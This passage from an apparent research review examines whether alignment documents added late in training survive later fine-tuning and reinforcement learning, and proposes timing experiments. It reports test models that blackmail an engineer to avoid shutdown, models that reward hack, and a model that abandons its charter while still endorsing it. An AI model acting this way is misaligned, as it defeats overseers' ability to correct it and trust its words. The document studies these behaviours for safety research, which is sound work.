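OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make AI misbehaviour more salient to a model, which could help it learn good conduct during reinforcement learning. There was a hint of something similar in Tice and colleagues' results, where early documents about misaligned AI lowered misalignment after post-training.

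OpenAI's summary attributes part of the fading to reasoning training. But the models still differed on the multiple-choice questions, where the scores of the aligned and ordinary models changed little during reinforcement learning. The agentic result therefore looks at least partly like a failure to generalise.

OpenAI added the documents at only one point, between pretraining and post-training, and suggests that adding them earlier might make their effects last longer. It did not test this, so it is unclear whether the documents failed because they came late, because there were too few, or because fictional scenarios are a poor way to teach an agent how to act.

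### Contrary examples and missing practice

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* controlled exactly what later training favoured. Its models acted as dispatchers in an invented shipping trade and chose a crew for each trading run. Some models first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that shares work out fairly, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

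The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion weights and saw 190 million tokens of these documents, counting repeats. After general instruction tuning, it trained on 8,192 examples of the dispatch task. The researchers then tested it on cases where the two rules led to different choices:

| Task examples | Charter documents: followed the charter | Profit documents: maximised profit |
|---|---|---|
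| Both rules agree in every example | 90% | 92% |
| 2% of examples favour the opposite rule | 13% | 46% |

Just 164 contrary examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents, but they were the only examples that distinguished the two rules. For the model with charter documents, the profit rule fitted all 8,192 examples and the charter fitted only 98% of them. A model that learned the task as well as possible would therefore abandon the charter, no matter when it had first learned it. The result shows that the documents were weak against contrary evidence, but it does not show that earlier documents would have been stronger.

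The change was hard to detect in conversation. The model with charter documents described and endorsed the charter about as often after the contrary examples as without them.

Effects also weakened when the fine-tuning data contained no contrary examples. In a second setting, the researchers wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language with eight unusual rules that they tested. They then fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on code that demonstrated only four of these rules. On questions designed to require the other four, its use of them fell from 75% before fine-tuning to 68% after training on a set of 256 examples and to 50% with a set of 1,024.

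The effect also depended on the training method. In a smaller model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when researchers taught the dispatch task by supervised fine-tuning. The gain was only 8 points with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, even though both rules earned the same reward. A version trained to reason first sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

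These results come mostly from one training run per condition, and none of the models saw the documents early in pretraining.

### Documents that prepare a model for fine-tuning

Late documents can also make later alignment training more effective. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such method, which trains a model first on documents about its spec (the developer's written account of how the model should behave) and then on conversations that follow the spec.

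The main test placed AI agents in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers behind *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* tested the released models again and found these rates of misaligned behaviour:

| Training | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment training | 51% | 67% |
| Alignment fine-tuning only | 14% | 48% |
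| Spec documents, then the same fine-tuning | 11% | 3% |

They also replaced some of the fine-tuning answers with answers that violated the spec. With 2% replaced, Qwen2.5 misbehaved 31% of the time if it had seen the documents and 65% if it had not. The documents helped less as more answers were replaced, and at 20% the model misbehaved as often as it had without alignment training. Qwen3 lost its gains more slowly and reached that point only at 80%.

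The documents' effects survived better here than in the dispatch task, probably because the other 98% of the answers supported the spec, whereas those in the dispatch task were neutral.

Another experiment tested whether documents change what a model learns from fine-tuning. The documents linked a liking for cream cheese either to affordable prices or to pro-American values. The researchers then fine-tuned models to like cream cheese and measured how strongly they favoured the linked value. To separate this from the direct effect of the documents, they calculated

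extra effect = (documents and fine-tuning − fine-tuning only) − (documents only − neither)

If the documents raised support for the value by 10 points on their own and by 25 points among fine-tuned models, the extra effect would be 15 points. Across six models and two values, the extra effect was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and not significant in five, so late documents can steer later learning but don't do so reliably.

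*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested how long such effects last by further fine-tuning the two released Qwen3 models on harmless examples unrelated to alignment. At its worst point, the model given only alignment fine-tuning lost 88% of its improvement over the original model, compared with 39% for the model that had also seen spec documents. Applied to the rates in the table, those losses would raise misaligned behaviour to about 46% and 26%, respectively.

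This suggests that text added before alignment fine-tuning makes the result more durable. But the evidence comes from a single run, and the more durable model had also received more alignment data. Adding the same documents after alignment fine-tuning would show whether the order mattered.

### Effects that lasted through reinforcement learning

The most positive evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why earlier Claude models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in the same kind of fictional dilemma. They concluded that safety training had mostly covered conversations, so when the models acted as agents, they fell back on what they had learned in pretraining.

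To change that background, they trained a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AI systems acting well. The stories were not specifically about blackmail. With a large, carefully made set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate after general fine-tuning fell from 65% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues then tested whether such gains would last. They prepared four versions of a model from the smaller Haiku class:

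- One had only general fine-tuning.
- One had constitution documents and then the same general fine-tuning.
- The other two had constitution documents followed by more targeted fine-tuning, either on avoiding harm or on questions about the model's values.

All four versions then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The advantage from the documents and the better fine-tuning lasted throughout, and the researchers report that it combined well with reinforcement learning. The first two versions give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the documents.

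This was an easier test of durability than OpenAI's, since the later training rewarded behavior similar to what the documents taught. Kutasov and colleagues chose these training tasks because they were the most likely to reduce misalignment even without the documents. They do not claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

They also changed Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour through fine-tuning alone:

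| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last set, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, so it was the least similar to the test. It also led to the best overall score on a broader test of misaligned behaviour. This is strong evidence that a model's behaviour can still change after pretraining, though it does not show how the model would have behaved if it had seen the same data earlier.

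### Why some effects lasted and others faded

The clearest difference between the studies is what the later training did to the behaviour:

| Late alignment data | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution documents | Reinforcement learning that rewards harmless behaviour | Advantage on the alignment tests |
| Spec documents and alignment fine-tuning | Unrelated harmless examples | At worst, 61% of the improvement |
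| Stories and articles about aligned AI | Reasoning training without safety data | Better answers to similar questions, but no average difference in agentic tests |
| Charter documents | Task examples, 2% of them contrary | 13% charter-following, down from 90% |

The results are less contradictory than they seem, because the tests also differed. Anthropic's document experiments mainly measured blackmail, one of the few tests on which OpenAI found a substantial benefit from aligned documents. Like OpenAI, Anthropic might have found little effect if it had tested its models on impossible coding problems.

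Token count alone probably does not explain the difference. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misalignment after general fine-tuning, while OpenAI used 340 million tokens of documents. OpenAI's documents also included each AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative, so a lack of reasons probably does not explain the difference either. Anthropic's constitution documents described the specific character that the model would later play, which may have helped. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the researchers gave the AI another name.

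Many of these effects were narrow. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on dilemmas like those in the test, the models improved on the test but not on separate audits. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes this as a common problem at Anthropic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His remark is about alignment training in general, not late pretraining data specifically.

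Documents also seem to change what models say about themselves more easily than what they do. The model that abandoned the charter still endorsed it, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar gap for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The researchers tried to break the link between reward hacking and broader misalignment with synthetic documents. The resulting model described its own reward hacking as more aligned than the original model did, but training on that reward hacking still made it more broadly misaligned.

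*Shallow Beliefs* suggests the scale of pretraining as one explanation, since hundreds of millions of tokens of documents may be too few to override associations learned from hundreds of billions or trillions. The cream-cheese experiments show that late documents can create new associations, so breaking old ones may be harder. If so, early alignment data might help by preventing bad associations from forming, but none of these studies tested that.

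### Early and late data under the same later training

Early commitment would gain support if early and late data both changed a model's behaviour at first, and then only the early effect survived. The few experiments that tested both do not show this clearly:

- Minder and colleagues' models with early reflections kept their lead on values, but most of that lead had appeared only during post-training.
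- Tice and colleagues' last-stage documents kept at least as large a share of their effect as documents spread throughout.
- Sam and colleagues' groups with earlier onsets had also seen more safety data.

Mixing safety examples into fine-tuning did more to keep models resistant to harmful requests than introducing reflections early. Across Minder and colleagues' models, fine-tuning on chemistry raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding safety examples reversed this increase regardless of when the reflections were introduced.

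OpenAI's experiment would be a good basis for a more direct test. Researchers could give one model the 340 million tokens early in pretraining and another the same tokens at the end, at similar learning rates. They would measure both models before and after the same reasoning training. To distinguish fading effects from poor generalisation, they would need simple agentic tasks that the models could attempt before that training.

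### The theory that models drift back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a general reason why alignment might wear off. They argue that further fine-tuning tends to return a model to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, as a stretched spring returns to its original length. The argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text:

1. Better prediction means shorter storage. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, which is 1 bit for a probability of ½ and 3 bits for ⅛.
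2. A model of limited size cannot represent every pattern in its data, so it keeps only part of the detail.
3. The theory treats the pretraining data, the alignment data and any later fine-tuning data as one combined collection, in which each set counts in proportion to its size.
4. The model saves the most storage by fitting the largest set well. When a small new set arrives, the fit to the smaller alignment set therefore suffers most.

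Under further assumptions about how common different responses are, Ji and colleagues derive this relationship for a small amount of new data:

loss of fit to alignment data ≈ c × k × loss of fit to pretraining data

Here k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data, and c is a constant the theory does not specify. With 500 billion tokens of pretraining data and 500 million of alignment data, k is 1,000, and fine-tuning would damage alignment far more than general language ability.

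They tested two predictions. The first was that moving a model back towards its earlier behaviour is easier than moving it forward. They saved three checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers (forwards) and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower loss in every comparison. For Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on one instruction dataset, the loss between the first two checkpoints was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards. However, the earlier checkpoints' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

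The second prediction was that a more strongly aligned model would revert faster. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training scored better before the negative training but worse after it. The scores fell quickly at first and then levelled off.

That pattern is suggestive, but the negative examples directly taught the opposite behaviour. The scores may have levelled off because the models had learned that behaviour rather than because they had returned to their pretraining state. The result also fits the spring analogy poorly, because in the theory a larger alignment dataset acts like a stiffer spring and should change less under the same pressure.

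The initial fall was faster in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). If both trends continued, alignment would be most fragile in the largest models. But the models were small by current standards, and the longest pretraining was only 1.5 times the shortest.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual examples. It proposes that a model drifts back most when fine-tuning examples differ sharply from what the aligned model would predict. This could help explain why a few contrary examples had such a large effect in the dispatch task.

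Because the theory combines all the data into one collection, a billion tokens of alignment text count the same at the start of pretraining as at the end. The theory predicts that dose matters but makes no prediction about timing, so it does not support early commitment as directly as it may appear to.

Even the prediction about dose fits some results poorly. It suggests that the much larger dose of documents that Tice and colleagues spread throughout training should have had more durable effects than the last-stage dose, but its effects were no more durable. This is not a decisive test, because the theory is about how well a model predicts text and assumes only a small amount of later training. The theory better fits the results from unrelated fine-tuning, where much of the alignment improvement disappeared.

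### The view that post-training dominates

The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI, takes nearly the opposite position. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written when Claude 4 was current, the group argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's alignment.

Its first argument is that Claude mostly behaved like the helpful assistant it was trained to be, rather than like the robots of science fiction. Claude even seemed to share its developer's interest in animal welfare, which most internet text does not emphasise. Unintended traits such as flattery also seemed to come from what post-training rewarded.

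The group also discusses an Anthropic experiment in which documents describing Claude as a frequent reward hacker made it more likely to hack. Even simple post-training that addressed the model's behaviour removed most of this effect. The AI Futures Project expects post-training to matter more as it takes up a larger share of computing power, though it acknowledges having no formal argument linking computing power to values.

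Several later results support this view. OpenAI found that additional reinforcement learning affected alignment scores more than the choice of documents did. In Anthropic's experiments, 3 million tokens of advice nearly eliminated misaligned behaviour in a model that had already finished pretraining.

Other results show that pretraining data still matter. In experiments by Minder and colleagues and by Tice and colleagues, models that had seen different text before identical post-training still behaved quite differently afterward.

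The example of Claude 4 is also less reassuring than it seemed. The model behaved well in ordinary conversations, which its safety training covered, but sometimes resorted to blackmail when acting as an agent, which that training hardly covered. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post similarly objected that models fall back on characters from pretraining in situations unlike those in post-training. Kutasov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, and their stories about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment with the later fine-tuning unchanged.

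The two theories therefore mostly describe different situations. Post-training has the most influence on behaviour that it covers well and keeps reinforcing. Earlier training matters more in situations that post-training leaves out, and possibly after unrelated fine-tuning has weakened the alignment. But "earlier" here only means before post-training. The model was trained on Anthropic's documents after ordinary pretraining, and they still changed the behaviour it fell back on, so that behaviour was not fixed when pretraining ended.

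## What would each answer require of a training plan?

If alignment-relevant behaviour settles early, developers have to finish their alignment data before pretraining starts, and correcting a serious mistake means pretraining again. If the behaviour can still be changed after pretraining, they can take a finished checkpoint, try several versions of the data on it, and keep the best. Late attempts are so much cheaper that developers will probably favour them while it remains unclear when behaviour settles.

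### Training decisions under each reading

| Decision | If early commitment holds | If late shaping holds |
|---|---|---|
| Curation against dangerous knowledge | Filter from the first token | Filter from the first token |
| Curation for conduct | Finish the filters, rewrites and added documents before training starts | Start with a rough version and improve it on a finished checkpoint |
| Conditional training | Choose the labels and apply them to the whole corpus in advance | Label a late stage densely, and change the labels between attempts |
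| Curriculum | Begin alignment data at the first token, and use late data for small adjustments | Concentrate alignment data late, at a high learning rate, and reinforce it afterwards |
| Repairing a mistake | Pretrain again | Repeat the late stage and post-training |

The answer for dangerous knowledge is the same in both columns because a filter applied late cannot remove what a model has already learned, and a developer can probably still teach withheld material later.

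Curating training data to shape a model's conduct is hard to get right the first time. Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 re-rate 975 documents that their classifier had put in its most harmful class. It confirmed 2.7% of those ratings and judged 61% of the documents harmless. These errors did little damage in their project, since a false alarm only added a reflection to harmless text. A filter with the same error rate would have discarded a lot of useful text. If models commit early, a developer who discovered such errors halfway through pretraining could do little about them.

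Early data can also stay in a dataset after the plan behind them is dropped. The same team added 60,000 documents for experiments on poisoning and implanted beliefs, and included facts about the persona's identity, such as its name, in about a tenth of the reflections. They later abandoned both plans, but the text is still in the data they released.

Conditional training requires choosing which harms to label before anyone has seen how the model behaves, and this is harder than the computation. Minder and colleagues' classifier scored a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens in about 579 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), less than a tenth of what they used to pretrain one of their larger models. Adding a control token later is technically simple, and the team did so for its comparison models before post-training, but a late stage would have to contain many labelled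 examples.

Under late shaping, the developer would also have to keep some alignment data in every later stage, including midtraining on code and reinforcement learning on mathematics, because those stages can change the model too.

### What a second attempt costs

Tice and colleagues put the cost of one base model with 6.9 billion weights at about 20,000 hours on H100 GPUs, for 550 billion tokens. That is roughly 36 hours per billion tokens. Assuming that every token costs the same, these are the prices of repeating different parts of the work:

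| What the developer repeats | Tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | 550 billion | 20,000 |
| Midtraining only | 50 billion | 1,800 |
| An extra late stage | 1 billion | 36 |
| Fine-tuning, needed after any of these | 4 billion | 145 |

The extra late stage is about 0.2% of the base model's training. The compute needed to train one new base model could instead produce about 110 late versions, including fine-tuning. Adding preference training would reduce that number somewhat.

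Suppose that a late version has only a 5% chance of working as well as early data would have. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 110 succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹¹⁰ ≈ 99.6%

This is why many late attempts that each take little compute can beat a method that is better on any single try. However, picking the best of 110 models on one test partly selects for luck and for data that resemble the test. And if early commitment is strictly true, each late attempt has no chance of success, so making more of them won't help.

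The gap is also large in a bigger project. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained a model with 32 billion weights. The main pretraining phase took 9.5 days on 512 H100 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024, or about 977,000 GPU-hours. Midtraining took about 1.5 days on 1,024 GPUs, or 37,000 GPU-hours. At the paper's price of $2 per GPU-hour, the main phase cost about $1.95 million and midtraining about $74,000.

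However, the saving shrinks when post-training uses a lot of compute. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-weight model from the company Reflection. Pretraining took just under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs, or at most 4.1 million GPU-hours. The main reinforcement learning run then used about 10,500 GPUs of the same type for four weeks, or roughly 7.1 million GPU-hours. If a new late stage meant repeating that run, it would take over 60% as much compute as starting again from the first token.

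Developers can avoid this by testing late data with a shortened form of post-training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* did so, using a tenth of the tokens in Olmo 3's post-training and leaving out its later stages. But the effects of late data depend so much on the training that follows that a version that performs best after short post-training may not do so after the full run.

Generating the data takes the same amount of compute for early and late methods, and it can take more than pretraining. Minder and colleagues spent about 13,000 GPU-hours generating reflections for models that each took 6,300 GPU-hours to pretrain. Pretraining a much larger model on the same data would take far more compute, but generating the reflections would not.

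Late experiments are also cheaper to run, because anyone can start from a public base model. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had existing base models write notes and reasoning about harmful and ordinary requests, then trained each model on about 200 million tokens of its own filtered output. The average success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B fell from 25.4% to 4.9%. The models largely kept this safety through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that contained no safety data.

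That result supports late shaping, but it doesn't compare late data with early data, because the team started from models that others had already pretrained. Part of the training text was in chat format, so the stage resembled fine-tuning more than the document experiments did. Late successes will probably keep accumulating faster than early ones, simply because far more groups can afford to run late experiments.

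### Hedging between the readings

A developer who doesn't know which answer is right can include a little alignment text from the start and a higher concentration near the end. In the closest existing test, Minder and colleagues trained a model on reflections throughout pretraining and again in midtraining. It did about as well on values as the model with only early reflections, and it resisted jailbreaks better.

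That model took about 7,600 GPU-hours, 20% more than the one with only early reflections. Most of the increase came from padding in the late stage, which better packing of the documents would remove. Both larger models with a late stage lost a little general ability, though this could be chance. The model with both stages also saw every reflection twice, so its results don't show that a small early dose would be enough.

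A developer training a model like Tice and colleagues' could hedge with less compute by replacing 0.1% of the pretraining text with alignment documents (0.5 billion tokens) and adding another 0.5 billion at the end. Those 1 billion alignment tokens would be less than a fifth of what Tice and colleagues used when they spread documents throughout training. Late stages usually mix in ordinary text to limit forgetting. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), half of a 600-million-token late stage repeated text the model had already seen. With the same mixture, the late part of the hedge would take 1 billion tokens, or about 36 H100 hours.

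Nobody knows whether 0.1% is enough. In Harwani and Zheng's experiments on early exposure, smaller models needed it for a larger share of training steps, up to 20–30% for the smallest. Those models were small text classifiers, so the figures do not apply to values in language models.

The main drawback of hedging is that the developer must write some alignment text before pretraining starts. The least disputed material, such as examples of honesty, makes sense for this early text, while details the developer may want to revise can wait for the late stage. Early safety data need not harm general ability. Sam and colleagues' models averaged 37.2% on seven benchmarks with safety data from the start and 36.1% with no safety data.

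Saving a checkpoint before the learning rate falls requires even fewer resources, only storage. A developer can later resume from it and add new data while the rate is still high.

### What developers do now

According to public technical reports, developers fairly consistently filter data before pretraining, change the data mixture in stages to improve skills, and teach safe conduct mostly in post-training.

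For Beam, for example, Reflection removed sexually explicit and similar material from the pretraining data, along with duplicates and sensitive personal information. It used midtraining for long documents, science, programming and software tasks. For safety, it trained a separate copy of the pretrained model and later merged that copy's behaviour with that of a more capable one. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the safety copy's fine-tuning data and 5% of its reinforcement learning mixture. Reflection plans to add filters for individual harms in future models.

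Developers routinely change the data mixture late in pretraining to improve a model's skills. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) says that training usually starts with diverse text and adds more high-quality mathematics and code later. Its team tuned the mixture most carefully in the later stages because they expected data quality to matter less at the beginning. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 6.4 trillion tokens of a first mixture, followed by stages of 1.4, 0.22 and 0.14 trillion tokens.

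Developers have also begun using post-training material earlier in training. The A.X K2 team included text formatted as instructions and answers in pretraining, and Ettinger and colleagues added instructions and written-out reasoning to Olmo 3's midtraining to prepare the model for later stages. Both teams did this to improve general capability. There is less evidence in these reports of developers doing the same for alignment.

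Companies that keep their models closed disclose less. In its summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic describes pretraining on large and diverse datasets and then post-training towards the values in its constitution. It does not say there whether any alignment documents came in between, although its researchers have published experiments with such documents. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, leading developers probably have more effective methods than the public ones. The public record is therefore a poor guide to how common late alignment data have become.

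### A proposed experiment

No published experiment has varied timing while holding the dose and learning rate fixed and measuring loss barriers. The design below is a proposal for doing so:

1. Train a main run on unfiltered web text, with a short warm-up and then a constant learning rate.
2. After 2%, 45% and 85% of training, make three copies. For the next 10% of training, a tenth of each copy's text consists of documents about AI conduct.
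3. Give the "aligned" copy documents in which AI systems act well. Give the "reshuffled" copy the same text in a different order. Give the "opposite" copy documents about the same situations in which the AI systems act badly.
4. Do this once with the learning rate at its peak during those documents and once at a tenth of the peak.
5. Return every copy to the same web text and the peak rate, then lower the rate to zero over the last 5% of training.
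6. Give every copy identical post-training, and repeat the whole experiment from three sets of random starting weights.

Each copy gets the same dose, 1% of all training tokens. Unfiltered text elsewhere avoids a problem in Sam and colleagues' experiment, where the late groups had seen only safe text beforehand. The main measurement for each combination of timing and learning rate is

effect = misaligned choices by the opposite copy − misaligned choices by the aligned copy

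Both copies read about the same situations, so familiarity with the subject cannot explain a difference between them. The readings predict different patterns after post-training:

| Documents begin at | Learning rate | Early commitment predicts | Late shaping predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Peak | The largest effect, including in unfamiliar situations | A small effect, because later text wears it away |
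| 2% | A tenth of peak | A smaller effect, but still larger than any late one | Almost no effect |
| 45% | Peak | A small effect, mostly in situations like those in the documents | A moderate effect |
| 45% | A tenth of peak | Almost no effect | A small effect |
| 85% | Peak | A small effect that fades in post-training | The largest effect, including in unfamiliar situations |
| 85% | A tenth of peak | Almost no effect | A moderate effect, limited by the low rate |

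The most informative comparison is between early documents at the low rate and late documents at the peak rate. Early commitment predicts that the early documents will have the larger effect, while late shaping predicts that the late ones will. If the effect depended on the learning rate and barely on the timing, neither reading would be right, and some earlier timing results would need reinterpreting.

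To help explain the pattern, researchers would measure barriers before post-training, on ordinary text and separately on text about AI assistants, after adjusting for weight changes that leave behaviour the same. The barrier between the aligned and reshuffled copies shows whether the model had committed to a basin when the copies separated. The barrier between the aligned and opposite copies shows whether different data pushed them into different basins.

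- If the late copies had no barrier between them and behaved alike, while the early ones differed in both respects, the basin argument would gain strong support.
- If the late copies had no barrier between them but behaved differently, sharing a basin would not fix conduct.
- If the late aligned and opposite copies had a barrier between them but the late aligned and reshuffled ones did not, new data could move a committed model to another basin.
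- If early documents had the largest effect but the decline did not follow the loss of the barrier, early commitment could still be right for reasons other than basins.

With only three starting points, the experiment would locate that decline roughly. Additional copies around the point of commitment would sharpen the test.

Post-training should leave some principles out, so that the test can detect what earlier data contributed. Two results suggest that this would work. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, GLM-4.5-Air's task training omitted two rules, and charter documents raised its use of them from 19% to 53%. When Minder and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example that cited a chosen article of their constitution, the early model still cited such articles about 21% as often as it did after full fine-tuning, while the ordinary model never cited them.

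The copies share the main run, so the cost is lower than the number of models suggests. For each set of starting weights, the main run takes 0.85 of a full run, and the copies take

6 × (0.98 + 0.55 + 0.15) = 10.08 full runs

Three sets therefore need about 33 full runs. Minder and colleagues' smaller models took 790 GPU-hours each, so 33 runs at that size would take about 26,000 GPU-hours, comparable to one of Tice and colleagues' base models. At the size of Minder and colleagues' larger models, the runs would take about 207,000 GPU-hours. The smaller runs might miss the effect, because starting early helped the smaller models much less than the larger ones.

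### What public checkpoints allow today

The cheapest test needs no training. Researchers could measure the barrier between the late aligned and misaligned models that Tice and colleagues released.

Olmo 3 allows a broader test because its developers released the intermediate checkpoints and the data. *KletterMix* (2026) shows how to branch from a checkpoint. It started five runs from a late checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model, trained each for about 12 billion tokens on one machine with eight GPUs, and varied only the data mixture. Each run began with a fresh optimizer and a new learning-rate schedule.

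Researchers could apply the same dose of alignment documents to Olmo 3 checkpoints from early, middle and late pretraining. If behaviour settles early, the later checkpoints should change less. This would test how easily a model changes at each point, but it would not show whether early changes last, because the runs would not continue through the rest of pretraining. Early checkpoints may also respond less just because they understand the documents less well.

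Researchers could also run the fairer test of late reflections from Minder and colleagues' checkpoints, using the ordinary model just before the learning rate falls. The original late stage took about 1,900 GPU-hours, much of it on padding, so a version with better packing should take less than a third of the compute needed to train a new base model.
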